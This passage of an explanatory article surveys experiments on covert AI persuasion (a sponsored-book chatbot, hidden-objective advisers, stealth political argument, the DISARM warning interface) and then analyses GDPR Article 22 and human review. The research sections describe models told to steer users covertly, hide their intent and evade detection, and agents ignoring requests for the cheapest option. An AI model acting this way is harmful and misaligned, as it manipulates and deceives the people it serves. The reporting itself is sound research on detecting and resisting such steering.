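| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
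| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

Putting sponsored books first had little effect. The search page's 22.4% was too close to 20% to distinguish from chance, and the chatbot that only changed the order did not do significantly better. Position mattered more for Expedia's hotels, probably because people had to scroll through a long list to reach the lower ones. Here, a search page showed ten books, and the chatbot fetched five at a time.

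Shoppers chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with a chatbot told to persuade as with the search page, and the researchers found no significant differences between the five models. The best predictor that someone would choose a sponsored book was caveats attached to the *other* books, followed by flat descriptions of them. Linking a sponsored book to the shopper's stated tastes also predicted success. Praise for the sponsored books did not, but the models praised them in almost every conversation, so there was little variation to analyze. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. If they hold up, a shopper would do better to ask what is good about the other four books than to discount the praise for the first.

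A chatbot promoted sponsored books less strongly when it had to hide its intent. It wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, compared with 67 more without that requirement, and it made fewer appeals to the shopper's tastes. This roughly halved its effect, from 41 percentage points above the 20% baseline to 21.

### Why most people kept the book

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five groups. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced active persuasion.

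Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have taken the dollar. But about two-thirds of people had already taken the dollar before they learned anything, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most participants evidently didn't want their book very much. Among those who kept their book, a drop of 5 percentage points is about one in seven.

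Because the sponsored books were a random sample, a reader whom the chatbot steered from one decent novel to another lost little and had no strong reason to prefer a dollar after finding out. The cash offer also can't show what people would otherwise have chosen. Someone who valued the sponsored book at $2 and a book the chatbot dismissed at $4 would still keep the sponsored book instead of taking the dollar. Offering to swap it for another book from the same conversation would have tested this.

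The result therefore suggests that the steering did little outcome harm in this shop. It has less bearing on process harm, because people can be content with a book they chose based on a slanted account. The drop was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

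An earlier paper, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), reports an experiment in which GPT-4 helped people choose between two products while subtly promoting one of them. The researchers estimated that 36% of participants would have chosen differently if GPT-4 had promoted the other product. This figure compares promoting one product with promoting the other. Compared with an assistant that promoted neither, the effect would be about 18 percentage points if both promotions worked equally well. The purchases were hypothetical, and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to lie.

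In both of these experiments, the promoted product could have been a good choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025; published in PNAS in September 2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues instead gave the adviser an aim that conflicted with the user's interests. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse options included a product that didn't exist, a subscription that was hard to leave and, for the emotional problems, blaming oneself.

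Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden objective, and its instructions gave it 100 points if the participant ended up with a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the best. A third had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality profile.

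According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the published version, the hidden objective increased preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones. The list of tactics didn't reliably increase the effect. In the 2025 version, about 60% of financial decisions moved to a worse option after a conversation with either adviser with a hidden objective.

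Even so, 86.8% of participants called the adviser with only a hidden objective helpful in the financial problems, compared with 78.9% for the adviser that also had tactics and 97.5% for the honest one. These ratings can't have depended much on the quality of the advice, because in the 2025 version roughly a third of financial decisions moved to a worse option even with the honest adviser. Similarly, users gave a thumbs-up to Claude conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

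People also ask assistants questions that don't come with a set of options. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a dataset of conversations in which 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for advice on questions such as "Should I start investing?" The model had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, such as encouraging risky investments, and a benign one or none in others. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

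Beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, but the median change was close to zero, so a few people must have moved a long way while many hardly moved. Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could tell these conversations apart. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to how far people moved, and that correlation was weak, at 0.14. Whether a tool found manipulative tactics didn't usefully predict the size of the change. Google DeepMind had similarly found in its experiments that using more tactics didn't make the model more effective.

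Language models given the conversation and the person's starting belief predicted the change better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Their predictions were still typically off by about 15 points, roughly the size of the average change. An auditor with only a transcript therefore can't say with much confidence whether the conversation influenced the person.

### Noticing isn't the same as resisting

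When the bookshop chatbot was meant to persuade, only 22.3% of shoppers reported noticing any bias. Those who did usually identified it correctly, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In Sabour and colleagues' financial problems, 13% of participants mentioned, unprompted, that the adviser with only a hidden objective might have another motive. That rose to 29% for the adviser that also used tactics, so the tactics seem to have raised too much suspicion to be worth using.

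Detection was much higher in Werner and colleagues' experiment, where 61% of participants noticed that the assistant was steering them. The steering had a somewhat weaker but still significant effect on those who noticed. People can recognize that an assistant is promoting a product and still be persuaded by the good things it says about it.

AI assistants can influence experts' choices too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from coincidences in data, analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. Four of the analytical choices had two defensible answers each, and the researchers randomly selected which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's favoured answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When asked afterwards to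 justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

Most of these specialists would apparently have defended the opposite choice as their own if the coin had landed the other way. One could still call this rational persuasion, because the agent made the best honest case for its side.

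Simple labels have not worked well. In the bookshop study, an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels cut the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a difference of about 10 points, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Detection accuracy was only 35.1% even with visible labels. That figure may understate how many people noticed the labels, because the survey asked whether the system had been biased, and some people may not think of ordinary advertising as bias.

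*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert, though most participants believed the label. The participants' response may have been reasonable, because the quality of an argument about, for example, paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, and readers can't learn a message's purpose from the label "AI-generated".

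Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes an experiment on autocomplete, the software that suggests a writer's next words. Biased suggestions moved the views of more than 2,500 participants on issues such as the death penalty and fracking, and neither a warning about the bias beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards prevented the shift. Participants wrote the essays themselves with the AI's help, and may have mistaken its words for their own thinking.

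### An interface that names the tactic

A more detailed warning worked much better in an October 2026 study. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted the harmful adviser from the PUPPET study and had 488 people ask it for advice. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the adviser's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained how it might influence the reader and what aim it might serve.

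Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's aim in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. Trust in the adviser's good intentions was 5.0 out of 7 in the ordinary window and 3.5 with DISARM. About 40% of the messages from people with the warnings carried on the conversation, and fewer than 5% confronted the adviser about its motives. People disputed the content of the advice or asked for something more specific more often than they confronted the adviser.

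DISARM may have worked where the "Sponsored" labels didn't because it flagged a particular sentence and explained what that sentence was meant to do. A label on a book doesn't reveal that the chatbot has just talked down the other four. But Smith and colleagues had no group that received only the initial notice, so the improvement may not have come from the explanations. Participants could also infer the answer the researchers expected from a screen announcing manipulation. Since every adviser in the study was manipulative, we can't tell from the results whether DISARM would also put people off good advice.

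The bigger obstacle is that DISARM currently works only if the manipulator cooperates. The adviser had to plan each reply by naming the tactic and aim it would use, and the interface read that plan. No company with something to hide would supply one. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly more than expected by chance.

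### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the conversation was about the topic the researchers wanted to influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an assistant that had to wait for the topic to come up. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

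The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument changed support by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The covert assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen the assistant mention it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention, and the topic had come up in about 3.4% of conversations.

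Only about half the covert group received the assistant's argument, but that explains only part of the gap between the covert and open conversations, because each mention was also weaker. Among people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Including the people who didn't receive it roughly halves that estimate. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People who received more of these passing mentions weren't any more persuaded.

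Timing may explain some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who'd had an opening for the topic in the final 24 hours, the estimate for those who received the argument rose to 0.14. This is only suggestive, because those people weren't a random group.

Users of the covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade than the control group rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, and unpaid users would have been free to leave.

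### Why the effects differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the units. The 21 points measure how many people switched to the side the chatbot argued for. On the five-point answer scale, the same conversation moved the average person by 0.49 points, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. That is closer to the roughly 10 points by which other chatbots have moved opinions on policy.

Prior opinions probably explain much of what remains. Few shoppers already know which of five unfamiliar novels they want to read, and the specialists in causal inference faced choices that the data couldn't settle. By contrast, many Americans already had firm views on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The chatbots that argued for one or the other moved opposing voters by less than 4 points, though PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* notes that this is considerably more than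 campaigns usually get from a video advertisement. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

The effect of stakes is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied the stakes alone. The bookshop gave its books away, and the decisions in Werner's and Sabour's experiments were imaginary. People might examine a fitness tracker more carefully if they were paying for it. In Google DeepMind's experiments, too, beliefs changed more than behaviour did.

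The contests between AI and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) come closer to real stakes. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. In the contest over attitudes, the AI moved people 5.9 percentage points further than the canvassers did, though the canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they are used to talking rather than typing. Another contest used real donations to charity, which cost people money, unlike ratings on a scale. But people choose whether to donate, and few will give money they need for essentials such as rent.

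Open influence had the larger effect in Velez and colleagues' main result, but openness may not be the reason, because the open conversation was also longer, stuck to one subject and came just before the questions. A smaller test in the same project partly separates these factors. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly favourable towards it for some people and balanced for others. The slant moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison with basic income is rough because the topic was different, but a hidden slant can evidently change opinions on an issue when the conversation is about that issue.

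Covert persuasion is less effective mainly because it requires restraint. The bookshop's chatbot was half as effective when it had to be subtle, and the covert political assistant could mention its cause only in passing. Participants easily recognised that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still influenced them.

### What an instructed model shows about a real product

Most of these experiments measure what a model can do when told to steer users. They show that an operator needs no special training or psychological expertise, since a hidden instruction to a widely available model is enough. They don't show that any company has given such an instruction, or how often ordinary users encounter one.

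The public occasionally notices when a chatbot steers users. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Such a crude intervention is easy to spot. A chatbot that only described four out of five novels flatly would produce no statement as quotable, but outsiders could still find the pattern by sending many identical requests and comparing the answers.

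Assistants can also favour an outcome when nobody has told them to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) gave 13 AI agents access to a user's profile and emails and had them choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. For identical requests, eight of the agents systematically chose more expensive options when the user appeared wealthy. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Wealthier people may often want a better flight, so this isn't always against their interests, but it plainly is when they have asked for the lowest price.

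In Slama, Souly and colleagues' *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), five leading models advised simulated users on donations, and all five favoured the organisations they themselves preferred. Neither study measured whether real people followed the advice. The two studies show that models steer users without being instructed to, and the experiments with instructed models show how strong steering can be. Combining these findings to estimate how much uninstructed steering changes people's choices would be guesswork.

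Real products could have weaker effects than the experiments, since users can close the window, ask someone else or ignore the answer. Their effects could also be stronger. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser would match sponsored products to each shopper instead of picking them at random, and that trust might build over many sessions. Velez and colleagues used only instructions, but a company could also train its model to persuade.

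The most reassuring finding, that covert persuasion has few opportunities, applies mainly to politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude during a week in September 2026, just before the final month of the US midterm campaign. Anyone using an assistant to manipulate voters would usually have to wait a long time for the subject to come up or introduce it themselves. A shopping assistant could steer users in every conversation, because customers begin by asking what to buy.

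## When does a recommendation become an automated decision under GDPR Article 22?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. When a loan officer relies on software to decide about an applicant, the law sometimes treats the software's output as the decision. By contrast, shoppers who picked a sponsored book after talking to a persuasive chatbot still made the choice themselves.

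### The parts of the rule

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) reprints the judgment with a commentary. The court held that Article 22 applies only when a case meets three conditions.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the Court of Justice of the EU reads the term broadly enough to include a computer-generated credit score.

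The decision must also be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, interests or performance at work. The GDPR covers only personal data, so Article 22 doesn't apply to a shop that shows every visitor the same bestsellers. Nor does it apply if the shop shows everyone the same list but sells the top place to the highest bidder, even though that list steers people.

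Finally, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's explanatory introduction gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. For other cases, the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) repeat a test that regulators adopted in 2018. The effects must be important enough to deserve attention, meaning that the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on them, or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against them.

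Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the court treats it as a prohibition. A company that makes such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

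A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The court expects any law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same protections and to require sound statistical methods and measures against discrimination. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. Companies must also tell people that they make automated decisions, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

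### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to pay what they owe. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't reveal which factors it used or how much weight each had. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

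The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA's automated score is only a preparatory act, because a bank employee makes the final decision. Neither company has then made a solely automated decision, even though a computer largely determines the result. According to Noguera, companies had generally believed that adding a person at the last step kept them outside Article 22, even if that person relied heavily on a score.

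The court thought this reading would leave a gap in people's protection and make the article easy to get around. OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She might demand one from the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The court closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision whenever the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. SCHUFA's software calculates the score without human help, so the automation condition is met even if a bank employee acts on the score later.

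This didn't make credit scoring illegal, but it meant that SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had identified only one possible basis for an exception, a German law on scoring. It doubted that this law was adequate, because the law regulates how companies use a score and not how an agency produces one. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, and noted that without a valid law SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition.

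The judgment concerns a prediction, not a recommendation, but a low score works much like a recommendation to refuse. Noguera expects the same reasoning to apply to health, insurance, housing and employment, where people also rely heavily on automated assessments.

### Proving that someone "draws strongly" on a score

The court didn't explain how strongly a bank has to rely on a score. It uses the words "draws strongly" in its final ruling, but elsewhere describes the score as playing "a determining role". These aren't quite the same, because a bank that gives a score half the weight in its assessment draws on it strongly, but the other half may determine most of the outcomes.

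The Court of Justice did not have to measure the score's influence, because the Wiesbaden court had already written "draws strongly" into its question and found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That finding describes how often the bank's decision agrees with the score, but measuring the score's influence would require knowing what the bank would have done without it.

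Suppose three banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores. The table shows how many applications each bank refuses, and how many it would refuse if its loan officers saw the same files without the scores.

| | Refusals with the score | Refusals without the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Bank B | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| Bank C | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Banks A and B look identical in their records, but Bank A's officers would have refused nearly all of the low scorers anyway, perhaps because their files show low incomes and unpaid bills, while at Bank B the score accounts for more than half the refusals. Bank C refuses low scorers less often, so it might escape the test if a court looked only at how often officers agree with the score. Yet the score influences its officers nearly as much as it influences those at Bank B.

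A court or regulator could, for example, estimate the missing column by having a bank give the same old applications to two groups of officers and show the score to only one group. No applicant would lose a loan, but officers who know they are being tested may read the files more carefully than usual.

If the bank uses a cut-off, its records might be enough to show how much the cut-off affects its decisions. People who score 599 are almost the same as people who score 600, so if the bank approves 10% of the first group and 80% of the second, a cut-off of 600 almost certainly explains most of the gap. This works only near the cut-off, because an applicant with a very low score might have been refused on other grounds.

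Corrected mistakes also provide evidence. Suppose an agency confused two people and raises one's score to correct the error. If the bank then approves a loan it had refused on otherwise identical information, the score clearly mattered in that case. There may be too few such cases to support a general conclusion.

An applicant can't do any of this, because they see only their own refusal, while the bank has the records. The GDPR's accountability principle requires a company to be able to show that it complies with the basic rules on processing data, which gives regulators a reason to ask for such evidence. It is less clear whether a company has to prove that Article 22 doesn't apply to it.

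The test also makes it hard for the agency to tell whether its scores are automated decisions, because it may not know how its customers use them. The same score could be an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to Bank B but only information when it goes to Bank A. An agency could protect itself by treating every score as a decision, or by asking its customers to report how often they depart from what the score suggests.

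Under this test, it doesn't matter whether the reliance is justified. A loan officer might draw strongly on a score because it predicts missed payments better than anything else in the file. The score then informs the officer well, but it is still a decision about the applicant, which makes sense because Article 22 protects the applicant rather than the officer.

### Explanations after SCHUFA

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that an explanation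 would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

An explanation of that kind shows only how an applicant's data influenced the score. To understand a refusal, the applicant would also need to know how the score influenced the bank's decision, which is what the "draws strongly" test depends on.

Regulators have an easier task when no human was involved, because they don't have to determine how far an employee relied on the software. In one such case, in 2025, the Hamburg data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit records. When the customers asked why, the company failed to explain the rejections properly.

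### When the user makes the choice

OQ was scored for someone else's use, whereas a feed platform analyses a user's behaviour and shows the resulting selection to that same user, who then chooses from it. One could argue that Article 22 can't apply to the feed, because the user makes the only decision that matters.

In *Guidelines 3/2025*, adopted for public consultation in September 2025, the European Data Protection Board writes that showing someone particular content through a recommender could itself be a "decision". It starts from the broad definition in the SCHUFA judgment and adds that the effect on the person may be economic or social as well as legal. Its examples are recommenders for housing and job offers, where the content someone sees could affect them for a long time.

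The Board says only that this "cannot be excluded", mainly where the consequences for people could be serious. This wording is from a consultation draft and may change before a final version.

The job example is persuasive because people can't apply for jobs they never hear about. Suppose two equally qualified nurses use the same website. Because of their past clicks, one sees vacancies for ward managers and the other sees only temporary shifts. The second nurse can apply for anything she sees, but the site has already excluded her from the manager jobs, much as a low credit score excludes someone from a loan. The comparison is weaker if she can find those vacancies with a simple search, because the site has then influenced her choice without removing an option. However, if the vacancies are on the tenth page of results, she is unlikely to see them even though she could technically still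 apply.

A platform could object that almost any recommendation would become a decision if users' own reliance on it were enough. If the SCHUFA test were applied directly, the same list would be an automated decision for someone who always takes the first suggestion, and so draws strongly on it, but not for someone who reads the whole list. The Board avoids this problem by starting from the seriousness of the consequences rather than how much the user relies on the list.

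But influence can matter under the regulators' 2018 test, where a significant effect on someone's "behaviour or choices" can suffice if it is important enough to deserve attention. The chatbot that persuaded shoppers to choose sponsored books significantly affected their choices, but getting one free novel instead of another is hardly important enough to qualify. Strong influence and high stakes therefore both seem necessary, though the guidance doesn't set a threshold for either.

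The European Data Protection Board judges whether an advertisement significantly affects someone by considering how intrusive the profiling is, whether the company tracks people across websites and devices, what they expect and want, how the advertisement reaches them, and whether the company exploits what it knows about their vulnerabilities. In the 2018 guidelines, regulators gave the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans and may end up deeper in debt.

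Several of these factors resemble features that philosophers associate with manipulation, such as being hidden or playing on a weakness. They describe how the influence works more than how large its effect is. An advertiser might exploit someone's loneliness without selling them anything, or change their life with an ordinary advertisement for a house. The factors make sense if they are rough predictors of a large effect, since regulators rarely have the data to measure the effect itself.

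Article 22's remedies would also be hard to apply to feeds. A person can review a refused loan, but nobody could review every ranking in a feed that may reorder thousands of posts a day for one user. It would be more practical to let users challenge the profile behind the rankings, for example by disputing a guess that they aren't interested in management jobs. Platforms could also rely on explicit consent, but the main result might be another box for users to tick, and Yeung's doubts about consent would apply there too.

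### Four systems compared

The table applies the three conditions to four kinds of system. Except for the credit score, its conclusions are inferences from the judgment and the draft guidelines.

| System | Is there a decision? | Is it solely automated? | Is the effect significant? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score sent to a bank | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on it | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
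| Ranked list of job applicants | Yes for applicants whom nobody considers, arguable for others | Yes for the ranking | Yes | Often |
| Video feed | Possibly | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Shopping assistant | Possibly | Yes | Not for a novel, perhaps for a loan | Depends on the purchase |

A ranked list of job applicants can be an automated decision for some applicants and not for others. Suppose a company receives 200 applications. Its software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and invites five people to an interview. A human chose those five, but nobody read the other 180 applications, so the software alone decided the outcome for those applicants. In *Is that your final decision?* (2021), published before the SCHUFA judgment, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out that a process with adequate human input overall can still be fully automated for some of the people in it, and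 that an early automated step can rule out some outcomes before a human gets involved.

If the recruiter opens all 200 applications but spends only a few seconds on those near the bottom, someone would have to measure the effect of the ranking. The company could take applications for a job it has already filled, shuffle them, and ask recruiters to choose again, as Expedia did with its hotels. If the same application gets far more invitations near the top than near the bottom, the recruiters are drawing strongly on its position.

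Some employers could rely on the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. A company with 200 would find that harder to argue, since a recruiter can read 200 applications in a few days. Even when the exception applies, a rejected applicant can ask for a person to review the application. How much the review helps depends on how carefully the reviewer works and what power they have over the decision.

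A video feed easily meets Article 22's automation condition. But the article refers to "a decision", and a feed affects people, if at all, through thousands of small selections. A series of cooking videos doesn't significantly affect anybody. X's algorithm shifted some users' political priorities, but no single post caused the shift. One could call the ranking rule or the user's profile the decision, and the court's broad definition of a decision might allow that. The case for applying Article 22 would be strongest if a feed inferred that a teenager had an eating disorder and kept showing them dieting videos, because the harm could be lasting and the system would be using a vulnerability.

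Whether Article 22 applies to a shopping assistant's recommendation depends on what the person is buying. The one-sided pitch for two sponsored novels is among the clearest examples of steering in the bookshop, but Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply to it. If the same assistant knows a user's income and debts and recommends an expensive loan because the lender pays commission, the user may spend ten years repaying it. That brings the case close to the Board's examples of housing and jobs.

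An honest assistant that recommended the cheapest loan would affect the user just as significantly. Article 22 isn't limited to harmful decisions and doesn't distinguish informing from steering, so it could apply to a helpful adviser as much as a dishonest one. Both would then need an exception and have to offer safeguards.

There is less doubt that a decision has been made when an agent completes a purchase. If an agent like those Mireshghallah tested buys a health insurance policy without asking the user to confirm it, no human makes the choice, and the consequences could be serious. Because the user asked for the service, the operator could probably rely on a contract or explicit consent. It would then have to give the user a way to reach a human and contest the choice, though this is of limited use once the policy is binding. If the agent can read the user's emails, it may also process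 information about illnesses or religious beliefs, and the stricter conditions for sensitive data would then apply.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have reworded Article 22 to list the circumstances in which companies may make solely automated decisions with significant effects, instead of opening with a person's right not to be subject to them. The list kept the same three exceptions, but the one for contracts would have applied even if a human could have made the decision.

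The first change might have made little practical difference, since the court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. A judge might still interpret an exception more generously if the law presented it as a permission.

The second change would have mattered more. At present a company has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, and regulators consider whether a less intrusive method would do. A lender with ten applications a week could easily have an employee assess them, so it would struggle to show that it needs software to decide. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that an employee could decide would no longer have counted against the lender. The employer with 200 applicants would have benefited in the same way. Applicants would have kept the right to human intervention, but they would have had to ask for it after the software had turned them down.

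The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament have to agree on a text before the change can become law. The Council moved away from the Commission's version early. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports that a compromise draft from the spring appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, and welcomes this. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the article as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and says that the draft no longer included the proposal to weaken it.

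The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, allows some uses of sensitive data for training AI and for biometric verification, and reduces the number of cookie banners. White doesn't mention any change to Article 22. That fits the earlier draft, but a news report could omit a small amendment, so the article may still have changed. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), describes the position as making most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection.

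Parliament has moved more slowly. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. The report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft from the civil liberties side, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS (*Data Privacy Ranking*).

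In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was divided. Talks with the Council can't begin until Parliament has its own position. For now, companies have to follow Article 22 as the court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

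## Does human oversight keep a system's advice from deciding the outcome?

A bank that uses software to assess loans can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee really decides each application and treats the software's output as advice. The "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA case concerns how heavily the decision relies on the score, while the rules on human review concern what the employee contributes to the decision.

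LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services in the UK, distinguishes two roles of human review in data protection law. Human review determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a separate legal duty. A council that adds a reviewer to avoid the rules on automated decisions may still have to show that the review is competent and timely.

### What counts as a real review

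European regulators' 2018 guidelines warned companies that they can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that led to final guidance in July 2025, sets out what a genuine reviewer needs.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software, and they must feel free to use it. When Polish job centres introduced software that profiled unemployed people, staff could correct its results, but they rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer saying that the ministry would check corrections and staff would have to explain themselves. Agreeing with the software took no explanation, so it was always the safer choice. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, suggests instead requiring case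 handlers to justify *following* the software's proposal.

Competence means knowing the subject and understanding at least roughly how the software reaches its results and when it goes wrong. Few people know both medicine and statistics, for example, so the Dutch regulator suggests that a team can share the work.

Reviewers must also examine the case itself, which usually takes time and more information than the software had. In one of the Dutch examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer who saw only the flag and a "confirm" button would not have known about the appointment.

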